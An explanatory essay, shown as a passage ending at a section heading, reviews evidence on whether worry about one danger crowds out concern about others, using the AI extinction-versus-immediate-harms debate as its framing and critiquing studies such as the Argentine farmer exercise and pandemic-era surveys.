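# Whether attention to one danger crowds out concern about others, and what this means for the debate over AI risk

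## What it means for one danger to crowd out another

In the study of how people respond to risk, crowding out means that attention, worry or priority falls for one danger because it has risen for another. A familiar example is the idea that people have only so much room for bad news, so a war makes them think less about climate change. Since 2023, people have made the same argument about AI. Some people stress existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their critics stress immediate harms such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud and job loss, and some of them argue that talk of extinction draws concern away from these harms. Ball (2026) makes this argument in the headline *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

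"Distraction" could mean that newspapers run fewer stories about biased hiring software, that readers feel less uneasy about it, or that a legislature postpones a bill on it to hold hearings about human extinction. Any one of these could happen without the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

### Attention, worry and priority

Attention is the time, space or thought that people give to a danger. Researchers measure it by counting news stories, posts or searches, or by asking people what they have been following. Few people dispute that it is limited. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, contrasts it with money, which people can save or borrow, whereas they cannot save unused attention for later.

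Worry is the unpleasant feeling that a danger may come about. Surveys usually ask people to rate their worry about each danger separately. Worry is milder and much more common than anxiety that disrupts daily life. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 6.5% of 461 British students scored as moderately or severely anxious on a scale with items such as losing sleep over climate change. Worry is much less obviously limited than attention. Someone who spends an hour reading about a war can't spend that hour reading about the climate, but they can worry about both without worrying less about either.

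A danger's priority is the rank, or the share of a fixed budget, that people or institutions give it. Priority is scarce by definition, since only one danger can come first and money spent on one cannot go to another.

### Three hypotheses about a new danger

The best-known hypothesis, the finite pool of worry, holds that people have a limited stock of worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the phrase to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who published on the subject in 1991. The psychologist Elke Weber established the idea in climate research. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tried to explain why global warming alarmed so few people and considered making it more frightening as a remedy. Weber argued that this might reduce concern about other risks, "as if people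 had only so much capacity for worry", so climate campaigners would have to consider all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind. As support, Weber cited Linville and Fischer's work, a 2004 study of Argentine farmers, and the observation that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), wrote that no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis existed. They distinguished it from a finite pool of attention, in which people who give more attention to one threat give less to others, whether or not their worry changes.

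The rival view, affect generalisation, holds that people who become more worried about one danger, such as a virus or a war, become more worried about others too. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, offer some reasons why this might happen. A severe shock undermines the assumption that the world is safe and predictable, and people who have watched power stations and hospitals fail may find it easier to imagine other systems failing.

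| Hypothesis | Attention to older dangers when a new one appears | Worry about older dangers when a new one appears |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | No direct prediction | Falls |
| Finite pool of attention | Falls | No direct prediction |
| Affect generalisation | No direct prediction | Rises |

A finite pool of attention is compatible with either a finite pool of worry or affect generalisation. Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic but worry about it did not. The finite pool of worry and affect generalisation predict opposite changes in worry, but both processes could occur in the same person, and a survey average shows only the net result. So a finding of no change in worry may mean that the new danger had no effect, or that two effects cancelled out.

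The table has no column for priority because an older danger can lose its place under any of the hypotheses, including affect generalisation, if worry about the new danger rises further. People may also move a danger down the list on purpose, for example by comparing a lethal virus with smog and deciding that the smog can wait. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, treat this deliberate reprioritising as a separate process from running out of worry. The two processes can look identical in survey answers. Liu and colleagues think deliberate reprioritising is likelier when two dangers belong to the same decision, as nuclear power and climate change do, than with a pair like COVID-19 and air pollution.

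### The crowding-out rate

"Crowds out" sounds all-or-nothing, but the loss can be of any size. The crowding-out rate is the amount that other dangers lose for each unit that one danger gains:

crowding-out rate = (total lost by the other dangers) ÷ (amount gained by the one)

Suppose one danger gains attention in the form of 10 more news stories a week. The crowding-out rate is the number of stories that all other dangers lose for each story the first one gains. If the others lose 10 stories, the rate is 1 and the total is fixed. If they lose 3, the rate is 0.3 and the total grows by 7. If they lose none, the rate is 0 and the dangers are independent. If they gain 2, the rate is −0.2 and the first danger has increased coverage of the others.

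A limit on attention or worry does not make the rate 1, though people who say that one danger distracts from another often talk as though it were. The limit only has an effect once people reach it. A person who could worry more, or a newspaper willing to print a longer edition, can give attention to a new danger while taking little from the old ones.

The rate also combines gains and losses that may affect very different dangers. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the pandemic data, found that higher news coverage of COVID-19 went with lower coverage of climate change and terrorism but higher coverage of economic problems and unemployment. If climate change and terrorism lost 6 stories between them and the economy gained 6, the overall rate would be 0 despite the loss. A claim about distraction therefore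 has to specify which danger loses attention.

Some measures make the overall rate 1 by arithmetic. If a researcher records each danger's *share* of all stories, the shares must add up to 100%, so the rate is 1 even in a month when every danger got more coverage. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien faced this difficulty with polls that let people name more than one national problem. In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), he counted the percentage of respondents who named each problem, because percentages of total responses would have exaggerated how much the problems traded off against each other.

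### Rating and ranking questions

The same difficulty arises with surveys, because some ask people to rate their worry about each danger separately and others ask them to rank the dangers. For example, a person might rate their worry about climate change at 7 out of 10 and their worry about war at 6. If fighting then breaks out, their worry about war might rise to 9 while their worry about climate change stays at 7. Asked to name the biggest danger, they would have said climate change before and would now say war. A pollster who asked for a ranking would be right that war had displaced climate change as this person's top priority, but wrong to infer that the person had become less worried about climate change.

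The oldest ranking question in American polling is "What is the most important problem facing the country today?" In Wlezien's account, an issue's standing depends on how much people care about it multiplied by how badly they think things are going, and the "most important problem" is the issue with the largest product. An issue can therefore gain or lose first place without changing itself. For example, it can move into first place because a war has ended. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) compared answers to this question with what people in the United States and Britain wanted their governments to spend money on, and concluded that the two measure very different things.

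The World Risk Poll, an international survey, asks people to name the single greatest source of risk in their daily lives. Liu and colleagues report that the share naming health rose from 14.67% in 2019 to 19.57% in 2021, while the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% to 0.38%. Because each person gives one answer, all other answers together had to lose the 4.9 percentage points that health gained, so the rate of 1 follows from the question's format. Pollution lost 0.24 points, or about 0.05 for each point that health gained. The figures show a change in which risk people put first, but they don't show whether anyone worried less about pollution.

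An index made from ratings can also behave like a ranking. Ogunbode and colleagues describe one from an earlier study of young British adults. It divides how often a person worries about climate change by how often they worry about seven other matters, such as money and relationships. They calculated that climate worry was dominant for 13.8% of the sample. If someone starts to worry more about money, the index falls, even if they worry about the climate as often as before.

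The wording of a ranking question can change the results a lot even when no new danger has appeared. In September 2009 Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned American adults to different versions of the "most important problem" question. With the traditional wording, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When others were asked which problem would be the most serious for the world in the future if nobody acted to stop it, 10% named the economy or unemployment and 25% named global warming or the environment, the most common answer. A change of method can also distort a trend. Until June 2025, respondents to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* first rated how important each issue was to them, then chose among those they had rated equally high. Since then they have picked from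 a single list of all the issues, so a jump across that month may be partly due to the new format.

Ranking questions may still be the better guide to what gets done first. Governments have to choose between dangers, whereas a person answering a rating question can give every danger a 10.

### Minds, news and institutions

Crowding out could occur in a person's mind, in the news, or in an institution's agenda and budget. A person has limited waking hours, a front page has room for only a few stories, and a legislature has limited time on its calendar. In a 1988 model of how social problems rise and fall, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk wrote that public arenas have "carrying capacities" and that problems and their promoters compete for a place in them.

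Some of these capacities can expand more than others. A ministry can hire staff or open a second office, but a reader can't. The rate could easily be close to 1 on a front page and close to 0 in a government that handles the two dangers in separate departments with separate funds. Conversely, voters might worry about both dangers as much as ever while a finance ministry cuts one programme to pay for the other.

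The levels do influence one another. Yeager and colleagues note that legislators learn what the public cares about from letters, telephone calls and polls, and Weber observed in 2010 that the Obama administration seemed to put climate legislation near the bottom of its list, about where the public had put it. But the levels don't always move together, so headlines and search data can be a poor guide to public worry, as they were in Britain during the pandemic. By the summer of 2020 the pandemic was dominating the news and web searches on environmental issues had dropped to new lows, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Fading attention to environmental issues may have a lasting impact* (2020). Yet when Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, they found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished (*Effect of “finite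 pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021).

### Other reasons for a fall

Even a correctly measured fall in concern may have nothing to do with the new danger, and may have begun before it. Web searches for "climate change" jumped to their highest level in years in the days after Greta Thunberg's speech to the United Nations on September 23, 2019. A comparison between that week and the summer of 2020 starts from a spike, and some of the drop would probably have happened without COVID-19. Researchers usually guard against this by using a longer run of data from before the event, or by making a comparison with people the new danger did not reach.

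Party cues are another possible explanation. Voters often take their view of an issue from the politicians they support, which can shift average concern without changing people's general capacity for worry. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who called climate change a top priority rose from 67% to 78% within a year, while the share of Republicans stayed at 21%. A limit common to all human minds would not obviously change concern in only one party. Weber attributed one of his own examples, a fall in the share of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009, to the financial crisis. But according to the same review, belief in climate change was becoming more closely tied to party over these years, so the drop in the national figure is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

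Finally, an event that raises worry about a new danger can also change the old danger itself. In China, the pandemic brought lockdowns that cleaned the air, so people in Nanjing might have worried less about smog because there was less of it. Liu and colleagues checked this explanation, and also whether greater trust in the government was responsible. Neither exposure to pollution nor trust predicted how risky people thought the air was, which strengthens the case for crowding out. The evidence is still not conclusive, because they questioned different people before and during the pandemic, face to face the first time and online the second.

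A common cause can just as easily be mistaken for affect generalisation. Some people worry more than others about nearly everything, so in a single survey worries will tend to go together whether or not one causes another. In Ukraine, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that people who said the war had changed their lives completely had more than twice the odds of being highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with those it had affected least. The finite pool of worry predicts the opposite. But the survey was carried out only once, in autumn 2023, with no pre-war answers for comparison, and the people whose lives had changed completely may already have been more worried before the invasion.

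## Laboratory studies of attention and threat

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman set out the classic account of limited attention in *Attention and Effort* (1973). In his capacity model, a person has a limited supply of mental effort at any moment and divides it among tasks. Two tasks interfere when together they demand more than the supply. For example, a driver can carry on a conversation on an empty road but will probably stop talking while turning across heavy traffic.

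In this model, the supply of effort rises when people are aroused or a task gets harder, although not by enough to meet every demand. People only partly choose how to divide it, because sudden noises, moving objects and the sound of their own name draw effort involuntarily. So a frightening event might take attention from other things, but it might also increase the total. The model covers effort from one moment to the next and doesn't predict how many dangers a person can worry about over a year.

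### Weapon focus

The best-known case of a threat taking attention from something else comes from research on eyewitnesses. People who see a crime tend to remember the criminal's face and clothes less well if the criminal held a weapon, which psychologists call the weapon focus effect. In a 1987 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, people watched a slide show of a man holding either a gun or a cheque at a restaurant till. Those who saw the gun looked at it more often and for longer than the others looked at the cheque, and they remembered the man less well.

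Fawcett, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Of guns and geese*, combined the results of many such studies and found an average effect of g = 0.53, or about half a standard deviation. At that size, about 70% of people who saw a weapon remember less than the average person who saw none. Real events produced much the same effect as laboratory ones. Steblay (1992), in *Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect*, pooled 19 tests with 2,082 people and found an effect of 0.55 on the accuracy of descriptions but only 0.13 on picking the right person from a line-up, the task that matters most to the police.

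Threat may not be the main reason weapons draw attention. Psychologists have found that a raw chicken or a stalk of celery harms memory about as much as a weapon does, and that a gun doesn't harm memory at a shooting range or in the hands of a police officer. These results suggest that people stare at weapons largely because they don't expect to see them. But Fawcett and colleagues found a larger effect when the threat was greater, so threat and surprise probably both contribute. If surprise explains much of the effect, a new danger would draw less attention as people got used to it, even if it remained just as serious.

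Recent eye-tracking studies have also made the effect look less dependable. Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2023), in *Revisiting the role of attention in the “weapon focus effect”*, showed 68 people in Germany a video of a robber holding either a gun or a phone. The gun did not significantly change how long people looked at the robber or how well they remembered him. When the researchers turned the video into a slide show, people looked at the gun more than at the phone, but they spent no less time looking at the robber. They must therefore have spent less time looking at the rest of the scene.

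In *Is a knife the same as a plunger?* (2024), the same team showed 162 people a robber holding a knife, a plunger or a water bottle. Viewers looked less at the robber when she held the plunger, but not when she held the knife, and they remembered her equally well in all three cases. An online version did produce a weapon focus effect, which disappeared when the researchers turned off the sound. The average effect in the literature is probably real, but it seems to depend on details that nobody fully understands.

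Even where a weapon does draw attention, it draws it away from a face or a jacket rather than from another danger. To learn whether one danger takes attention from another, researchers need to show the same person two dangers.

### Worry and the dot-probe task

The dot-probe task comes close to doing this. Two words, one threatening (such as "cancer") and one neutral, appear on a screen for a fraction of a second, usually one above the other. Both words vanish, a dot or other mark appears where one of them was, and the person presses a key as fast as possible. After many trials, the researcher takes the average response time when the mark replaces the neutral word and subtracts the average when it replaces the threatening one. A positive result suggests that the person's attention was already on the threatening word.

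If attention to dangers came from a fixed pool, someone absorbed in one worry would have less left for other threats. Oathes, Squillante and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Worry on Attention to Threat*, tested 56 students with low to normal levels of everyday worry. Each student did the task twice. In one session they spent 30 seconds before each block of eight trials worrying as intensely as they could about a topic of their own choice, and in the other they spent the time subtracting sevens from 1,320. They had to read the top word aloud, so that their attention was on the top of the screen. The average response times, in milliseconds, were:

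| Position of the mark | Words on the screen | After worrying | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (attended) | One threatening, one neutral | 492 | 527 |
| Top (attended) | Both neutral | 513 | 513 |
| Bottom (unattended) | One threatening, one neutral | 539 | 547 |
| Bottom (unattended) | Both neutral | 515 | 554 |

After worrying, students responded to a mark at the top 21 milliseconds faster if one of the words had been threatening. Worry about an exam or a relationship had apparently made them more alert to threats in general, the opposite of what we would expect from a fixed pool. But a threatening word also slowed their responses to a mark at the bottom by 24 milliseconds, about as much as it sped them up at the top. Total attention across a screen therefore seems roughly fixed, even though attention to threats grew.

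The comparison with arithmetic exaggerates the effect of worry. After a threatening word, students responded to marks in the top position about 36 milliseconds faster in the worry session than in the arithmetic session, but about 14 of those milliseconds arose because threatening words slowed them down after arithmetic. More seriously, the standard calculation, which compares responses to marks that replaced the threatening word with responses to marks that replaced the neutral one, showed no difference between worry and arithmetic. The positive result comes from comparing trials that had a threatening word anywhere on the screen with trials that had none. Oathes and colleagues had predicted this result, but other researchers have disputed that it shows a bias towards threat.

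*Verbal worry facilitates attention to threat in high-worriers* (Williams, Mathews and Hirsch, 2014) reports an experiment with 50 people who worried a lot. Half were told to worry in words and half in mental images. On the standard measure, the people who worried in words responded 7 milliseconds faster to marks that replaced threatening words. Those who worried in images showed no clear bias either way. The threatening words covered money, health, relationships and several other subjects, so most of them probably had little to do with the worry each person had chosen. Everyone in the experiment worried, so the difference may have arisen because worrying in words increased attention to threat or because worrying in images reduced it.

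The effect may also depend on who is worrying. In *Automaticity of Attentional Bias to Threat in High and Low Worriers* (Goodwin, Eagleson and colleagues, 2016), 52 people were tested after worrying for five minutes. Habitual worriers showed a bias of 4 milliseconds towards threatening words, while people who seldom worried showed a bias of about 3 milliseconds away from them. In half of the trials, participants also had to hold six digits in memory. If noticing threats and remembering digits drew on the same limited capacity, the digits should have reduced the bias. They made no difference, which suggests that noticing a threat is mostly automatic and takes little effort.

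The main objection to all three studies is that the dot-probe task is unreliable. With a reliable measure, people who show a strong bias in half of the trials should also show one in the other half. In *The talking heads attentional bias assessment task*, Mazidi, MacLeod and colleagues (2026) cite consistency scores of 0.22 and 0.27 from earlier studies, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. Colin MacLeod helped invent the original task. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* reports the largest test, in which 9,600 people took part and no version had a reliability above zero. Those versions used pictures of faces, scenes, snakes and spiders, so the results don't directly cover the experiments with words, but those experiments probably share the problem to some extent.

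Oathes and colleagues anticipated this kind of criticism, arguing that reliability matters less when an experiment changes people's state of mind than when it compares their lasting traits. They are partly right, because a noisy measure can still detect a large difference between groups if enough people are tested. But Williams and Goodwin and their colleagues were looking for gaps of 10 milliseconds or less between groups of about 25 people, and with a measure this noisy, gaps of that size could easily be chance. Mazidi and colleagues describe a newer task that flashes two marks at once and records which one the person saw. An earlier study put its consistency at 0.97, and we would learn more from repeating the worry experiments with it than from the three existing studies combined. For now, the existing studies are weak evidence that worry makes people more alert to other threats, and they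 don't support the idea that it makes people less alert to them.

### Where the finite pool came from

Linville and Fischer's 1991 paper *Preference for Separating or Combining Events*, the usual source for the finite pool of worry, was about the timing of good and bad events. They asked people, for example, whether they would rather two bad things happened on the same day or on different days, and most preferred different days.

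The preference for having losses on different days puzzled economists and psychologists who thought that each further loss hurts less than the one before. If losing $50 hurts by 10 units and losing $100 hurts by only 16, then two $50 losses should hurt by 16 units on the same day and by 20 on different days, so people should want them on the same day. Linville and Fischer explained the preference with their renewable resources model, in which people have a limited stock of emotional and other resources for coping with bad events. Each event uses up some of the stock, and people want time for it to recover before the next one.

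Roelofsma and Versteeg (2012), in *Preference for Combining or Separating Events in Human and Avatar Decisions*, gave people the same choice problems and found the same preference, except when an avatar acted for the participant. This gives the finding some support. But Linville and Fischer asked about preferences between imagined schedules, and people can prefer to spread out bad news for many reasons. They did not make people more worried about one thing and then measure their worry about another.

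Their model also differs in what it treats as limited, which is the ability to cope with bad feelings rather than the feelings themselves. Someone who has used up that ability would presumably take the next piece of bad news harder, whereas under the finite pool of worry hypothesis they would worry about it less. One idea leads to the other only if worrying itself uses up the resources for coping and people who run low on them stop worrying. That could be true, but the 1991 experiments didn't test it.

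Later work on combined bad events doesn't fit a fixed total either. In *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, Seta, Haire and Seta (2008) asked 20 students to imagine either one very bad event, such as major car trouble, or a very bad event together with a trivial one, getting food on their shirt. On a scale from 0 to 100, the students felt less bad about the pair (47) than about the single event (59), and 15 of the 20 said they would rather have the pair. When two events were about equally bad, people felt worse about both than about one alone. Seta and colleagues think that people partly add up bad events and partly average them, and that a trivial event lowers the average.

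Their results also depended on how they asked. A separate group rated each event on its own, and the two ratings totalled 78, compared with 53 for people who rated only the very bad event. If people had a fixed pool of bad feeling, the total would have stayed at 53. These were imagined mishaps rather than real dangers, and people could give a second event a high rating without giving anything up, but the study does show that an overall feeling can fall while the sum of the separate feelings rises.

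### When threats become rarer

If people had a finite pool of worry that stayed the same size, removing one danger would free some of it for others. An experiment with faces seems at first to show this. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 800 computer-generated faces that ranged from very threatening to not very threatening, and asked whether each person was a threat. After 200 faces, they made threatening faces rarer for some participants, who then started to call faces threatening that they would earlier have judged harmless. Participants who kept seeing threatening faces at the same rate did not change their judgements.

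Levari and colleagues found that people count milder cases as threats when serious ones become rarer, and that a similar shift occurs when people judge colors and research ethics. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent. As unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A tendency to maintain a steady level of perceived threat therefore can't be the general explanation. Levari and colleagues think that people judge each case by comparing it with others they have recently seen.

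A steady level would also require people to go on finding as many threats as before. The experiment showed only that people became more likely to see a given face as a threat, which could happen even while the total number of threats they perceived fell. In other tasks, rarity makes targets easier to miss. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes two experiments in which people looked for particular objects among others and missed rare targets more often than common ones, whether or not the targets were threatening.

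Comparison between dangers can also look like crowding out. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less willing to call borderline dots blue. If people judge dangers in the same way, a run of catastrophes would make moderate dangers seem milder, even if people's capacity for worry were not exhausted. A limited capacity for worry implies that concern should also fall for dangers as bad as the new one, whereas comparison gives no reason to expect this. However, Levari and colleagues tested an increase in frequency only with dots, and their experiments with faces measured whether people judged a face to be threatening, not how much it worried them.

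### From seconds to months

Almost all of these experiments measure what happens while a threat is on the screen or a worry is fresh in someone's mind. Concern about pandemics, wars or AI is mostly different, since people can be very concerned about a danger and not think about it for days.

In *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention*, Sisk, Toh and colleagues (2022) tested whether concern about COVID-19 affects attention. Between October 2020 and February 2021, they asked 234 American adults how concerned they were about catching COVID-19, losing income and similar possibilities, then gave them four tests of attention. The tests involved finding a letter among others, remembering colours, watching a stream of city pictures for the occasional mountain, and switching between two rules for pressing keys. People who were very concerned about COVID-19 did just as well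 as people who were hardly concerned. The strongest correlation between concern about health or money and performance was about −0.07.

People whose minds wandered more during a test, however, did worse at switching between rules (a correlation of −0.28) and probably at watching for mountains, though not at finding letters. Sisk and colleagues therefore distinguish latent concerns, which a person holds without thinking about them, from active ones, which occupy their thoughts. People who were more concerned about COVID-19 thought about it only slightly more during the tests (a correlation of 0.13), and half of the participants thought about it 0.4% of the time or less. These are correlations, and people may let their minds wander because they are already doing badly. Even so, a latent concern seems to take up so little attention that a person could hold a great many at once.

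A worry may take more attention from other things when something has just brought it to mind. Sisk and colleagues took their rule-switching test from a well-known but disputed study of poverty by Anandi Mani and colleagues, who asked shoppers to think about paying for a car repair before taking tests of reasoning and cognitive control. Shoppers on low incomes did worse after thinking about a $1,500 repair than after thinking about a $150 one, while richer shoppers did about equally well in both cases. If this result holds up, a headline about human extinction could also draw a reader's attention away from whatever they were thinking about a moment earlier.

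A momentary limit on attention wouldn't mean that the reader cares less about biased hiring software a month later. Someone who can think about only one danger at a time can still think about a dozen in a week, and even in Linville and Fischer's model, depleted resources recover. A limit on concern over months would have to come from something that doesn't recover overnight, such as the number of hours people are willing to spend on bad news, which a half-hour experiment can't measure.

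## Experiments that raise one worry and measure the others

The most direct test of whether one worry displaces another is to frighten people about one danger and then ask how worried they are about others. Few researchers have done this, and the experiment most often cited in support of the finite pool of worry had 14 participants.

### A story about one death

The best-known evidence for affect generalisation comes from experiments first described in a one-page report, *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981). People read a newspaper-style account of one person's death, believing they were helping with a study of newspaper reporting. The stories were graphic but contained almost no information about how often people die that way. The readers then estimated how many deaths various causes produce, in a questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the story. For those who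 had read about leukaemia, for example, some of the causes were similar, such as stomach and lung cancer, and others were unrelated, such as tornadoes and plane crashes. A control group made the same estimates without reading a story.

Readers of the leukaemia story gave estimates about 40% higher than the control group's for all the causes of death. Tversky and Johnson had thought the story might raise estimates for leukaemia alone, or for leukaemia and, to a lesser extent, similar diseases. *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, the fuller paper they published in 1983, reports a 74% rise in its first experiment. In both versions, similarity made little difference, so a story about leukaemia raised estimates for tornadoes about as much as for lung cancer.

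A further experiment suggests why. Some people read a depressing story about a run of bad events in someone's life that didn't mention death or risk, and their estimates rose by almost as much. Estimates for divorce and bankruptcy rose too. In the 1983 paper, a happy story lowered estimates by a comparable amount. Reading about one danger apparently raised estimates for others by putting people in a bad mood, and a bad mood from any other source would have had the same effect.

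This is evidence against the idea that alarm about one danger makes others seem smaller, but it has limits. A bad mood may lift within the hour, and the estimates would presumably fall with it. People can also raise their estimate of how many people tornadoes kill without becoming more worried about tornadoes. And psychologists have since found that people prone to anger tend to be more optimistic about the future, so a danger that makes people angry may not make other dangers seem more common.

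### Fourteen Argentine farmers

The founding test of the finite pool of worry is the study of Argentine farmers that Weber cited in 2006. *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004), a technical report on how farmers use seasonal forecasts, describes the study in a few paragraphs.

In September 2002, 14 farmers from the Pampas planned a season's crops for two imaginary farms of six plots each. They had past climate records, the expected crop prices and the planting history of each plot. They then received a forecast of La Niña conditions, which in that region mean a very dry spring, and planned the season again. Everything else stayed the same, including the political situation, which the exercise took from real life. In each round the farmers rated how worried they were about four things, from 0 (not at all) to 10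 (extremely). Their average ratings were:

| Worry | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Change | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political situation | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 | 0.05 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 | 0.05 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 | Not significant |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 | Not reported |

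Hansen and colleagues pointed to the first two rows, where worry about the climate went up and worry about politics went down. But total worry rose by 2.4 points, which could not happen if the pool of worry were fixed. Climate worry rose by 0.9 points and the other three worries together rose by 1.5, so the overall crowding-out rate was about −1.7. For politics alone, the rate was about 0.6.

A defender of the finite pool could reply that the four worries were not separate. Buying fertiliser is riskier in a dry year, so worry about input prices may have been partly worry about the drought. Politics would then be the only clearly separate danger, and worry about it did fall. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the case for the finite pool depend on a drop of half a point among 14 people.

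The statistical evidence for the drop is also weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in their report, Hansen and colleagues give a p-value below 0.05 for a result (a t of 1.90 with 13 degrees of freedom) that reaches that level only in a one-tailed test, which tests for a change in one direction. If they tested the worries in the same way, the ordinary two-tailed p-value for politics could be as high as 0.2. They also measured three other worries, any of which might have fallen. If the forecast affected none of them, and the three varied independently, there would still be about a 27% chance that at least one would fall enough to pass a one-tailed test at the 0.10 level.

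The order of the two rounds creates another problem. Every farmer did the exercise first without the forecast and then with it, and no comparison group did it twice without one, so we can't tell which changes the forecast caused and which would have happened anyway on a second attempt. For instance, the highest of the four averages fell and the lowest rose the most, narrowing the gap between them from 3.9 points to 1.9. Much the same pattern would have appeared if farmers had simply given less extreme answers the second time.

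As a second piece of evidence, Hansen and colleagues reported that within each round, the farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate. The correlation was −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. This is mildly surprising, because worries measured in the same survey are usually positively correlated. But with 14 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the usual level, and the 95% confidence interval around −0.50 runs from about −0.81 to 0.04. The second correlation adds little to the first because both come from the same farmers. The report also gives the correlation for only one of the six possible pairs of the four worries. Even a solid negative correlation could have arisen because the farmers most exposed to drought were not the ones most exposed to taxes.

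### How later papers describe the study

Hansen and colleagues were fairly careful, writing that they had found "some evidence" of the tendency, but later descriptions are less careful. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) calls the study the first and only empirical test of the hypothesis and points out its small sample. It also says that farmers who saw the pessimistic forecast had "lower concern about other risks" than those in a control condition. In fact, the same farmers gave both sets of ratings, and only one of the three other worries fell.

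Evensen and colleagues found little sign of a finite pool in their survey, but they begin their abstract by stating that research "reveals" one. Weber seems to have become more cautious by 2023, when Sisco, Weber and colleagues wrote that there was no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis.

### Stopping after one protective step

Hansen and colleagues also looked for the single-action bias, the tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, even when several steps would be better. The usual explanation is that the first step relieves the worry that prompted it. If so, people might do too little about a danger even when no other danger competes for their worry.

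The planning exercise showed no such bias. The farmers rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of decision, such as which crops to plant and how to sell them. After the forecast, three of the ratings barely changed, and the rating for how to sell the crops rose from 7.8 to 8.4. Farmers who planned to give more attention to one kind of decision did not plan to give less to another. Hansen and colleagues suggest that an imaginary plan may not relieve worry the way a real step would.

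They did find something like the bias in what farmers did on their own land. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have ever bought crop insurance (−0.47). But only 8% of the farmers used irrigation, and no questionnaire had more than 27 respondents, so the first correlation depends on about two farmers. Storage mainly protects a farmer against having to sell when prices are low, and irrigation doesn't help with that. A farmer could therefore sensibly have one without the other, whether or not building a grain store had made them less worried.

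### A pandemic and a history of doors

Ekinci and Van Lange ran a much better test in May 2021, using two experiments they had registered in advance. In the first, they randomly assigned 402 people in the United Kingdom to read one of two illustrated texts, either a bleak account of where the COVID-19 pandemic was heading, covering both health and the economy, or a history of doors. To strengthen the effect, they then asked the first group to write about what worried them most about the pandemic, and the second about what they would look for when buying a door.

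The pandemic text made people more anxious. Its readers rated their anxiety at 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36 for those who had read about doors. But it made no clear difference to what they were willing to do about climate change. Each participant had a chance of winning a £10 bonus and decided in advance how much of it to give to an environmental charity. The pandemic group offered 5 pence more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 56 pence less to 65 pence more. Their stated intentions to act, such as by buying greener products or persuading others, were 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

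The second experiment used the same texts with 400 other people and asked about refugees. Anxiety rose by about 16 points, but donations to a refugee charity and intentions to help refugees again did not change significantly. Participants in both experiments also chose topics to read about next. In the first, people who had just read about COVID-19 had about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it as one of two topics, but this did not happen in the second. The pandemic text did not reduce the number of social issues people chose in either experiment, although that count included COVID-19 itself.

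Ekinci and Van Lange concluded that their results supported neither the finite pool of worry nor affect generalisation. They offered several possible reasons: the two processes may have cancelled out, the anxiety may have faded before people decided what to donate, and the comparison group was living through the pandemic too.

A more basic problem is that the researchers never asked people how worried they were about climate change or refugees. They measured overall anxiety and willingness to act, so someone could have become less worried about the climate and still given the same amount to charity. But if the pandemic text had only moved a fixed amount of worry from other dangers to COVID-19, overall anxiety would not have risen by 11 or 16 points. The people who read about doors averaged only 36 and 32 out of 100, so most participants probably had plenty of room for more anxiety. There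 could still be a limit, but at a level that a short text doesn't reach.

One result from the first experiment does look like such a limit. The text raised anxiety by about 17 points among people who were not usually anxious, but by only about 4 among people who usually were, as if the second group had less room for more anxiety. The difference did not appear in the second experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

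People who felt closer to COVID-19, often because they or someone they knew had direct experience of it, gave more in both experiments and had stronger intentions to help. Ekinci and Van Lange see this as a hint of affect generalisation. But they did not assign people to feel close to the pandemic, and those who did may already have been more generous or more attentive to other people's troubles.

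### Surveys that put one danger first

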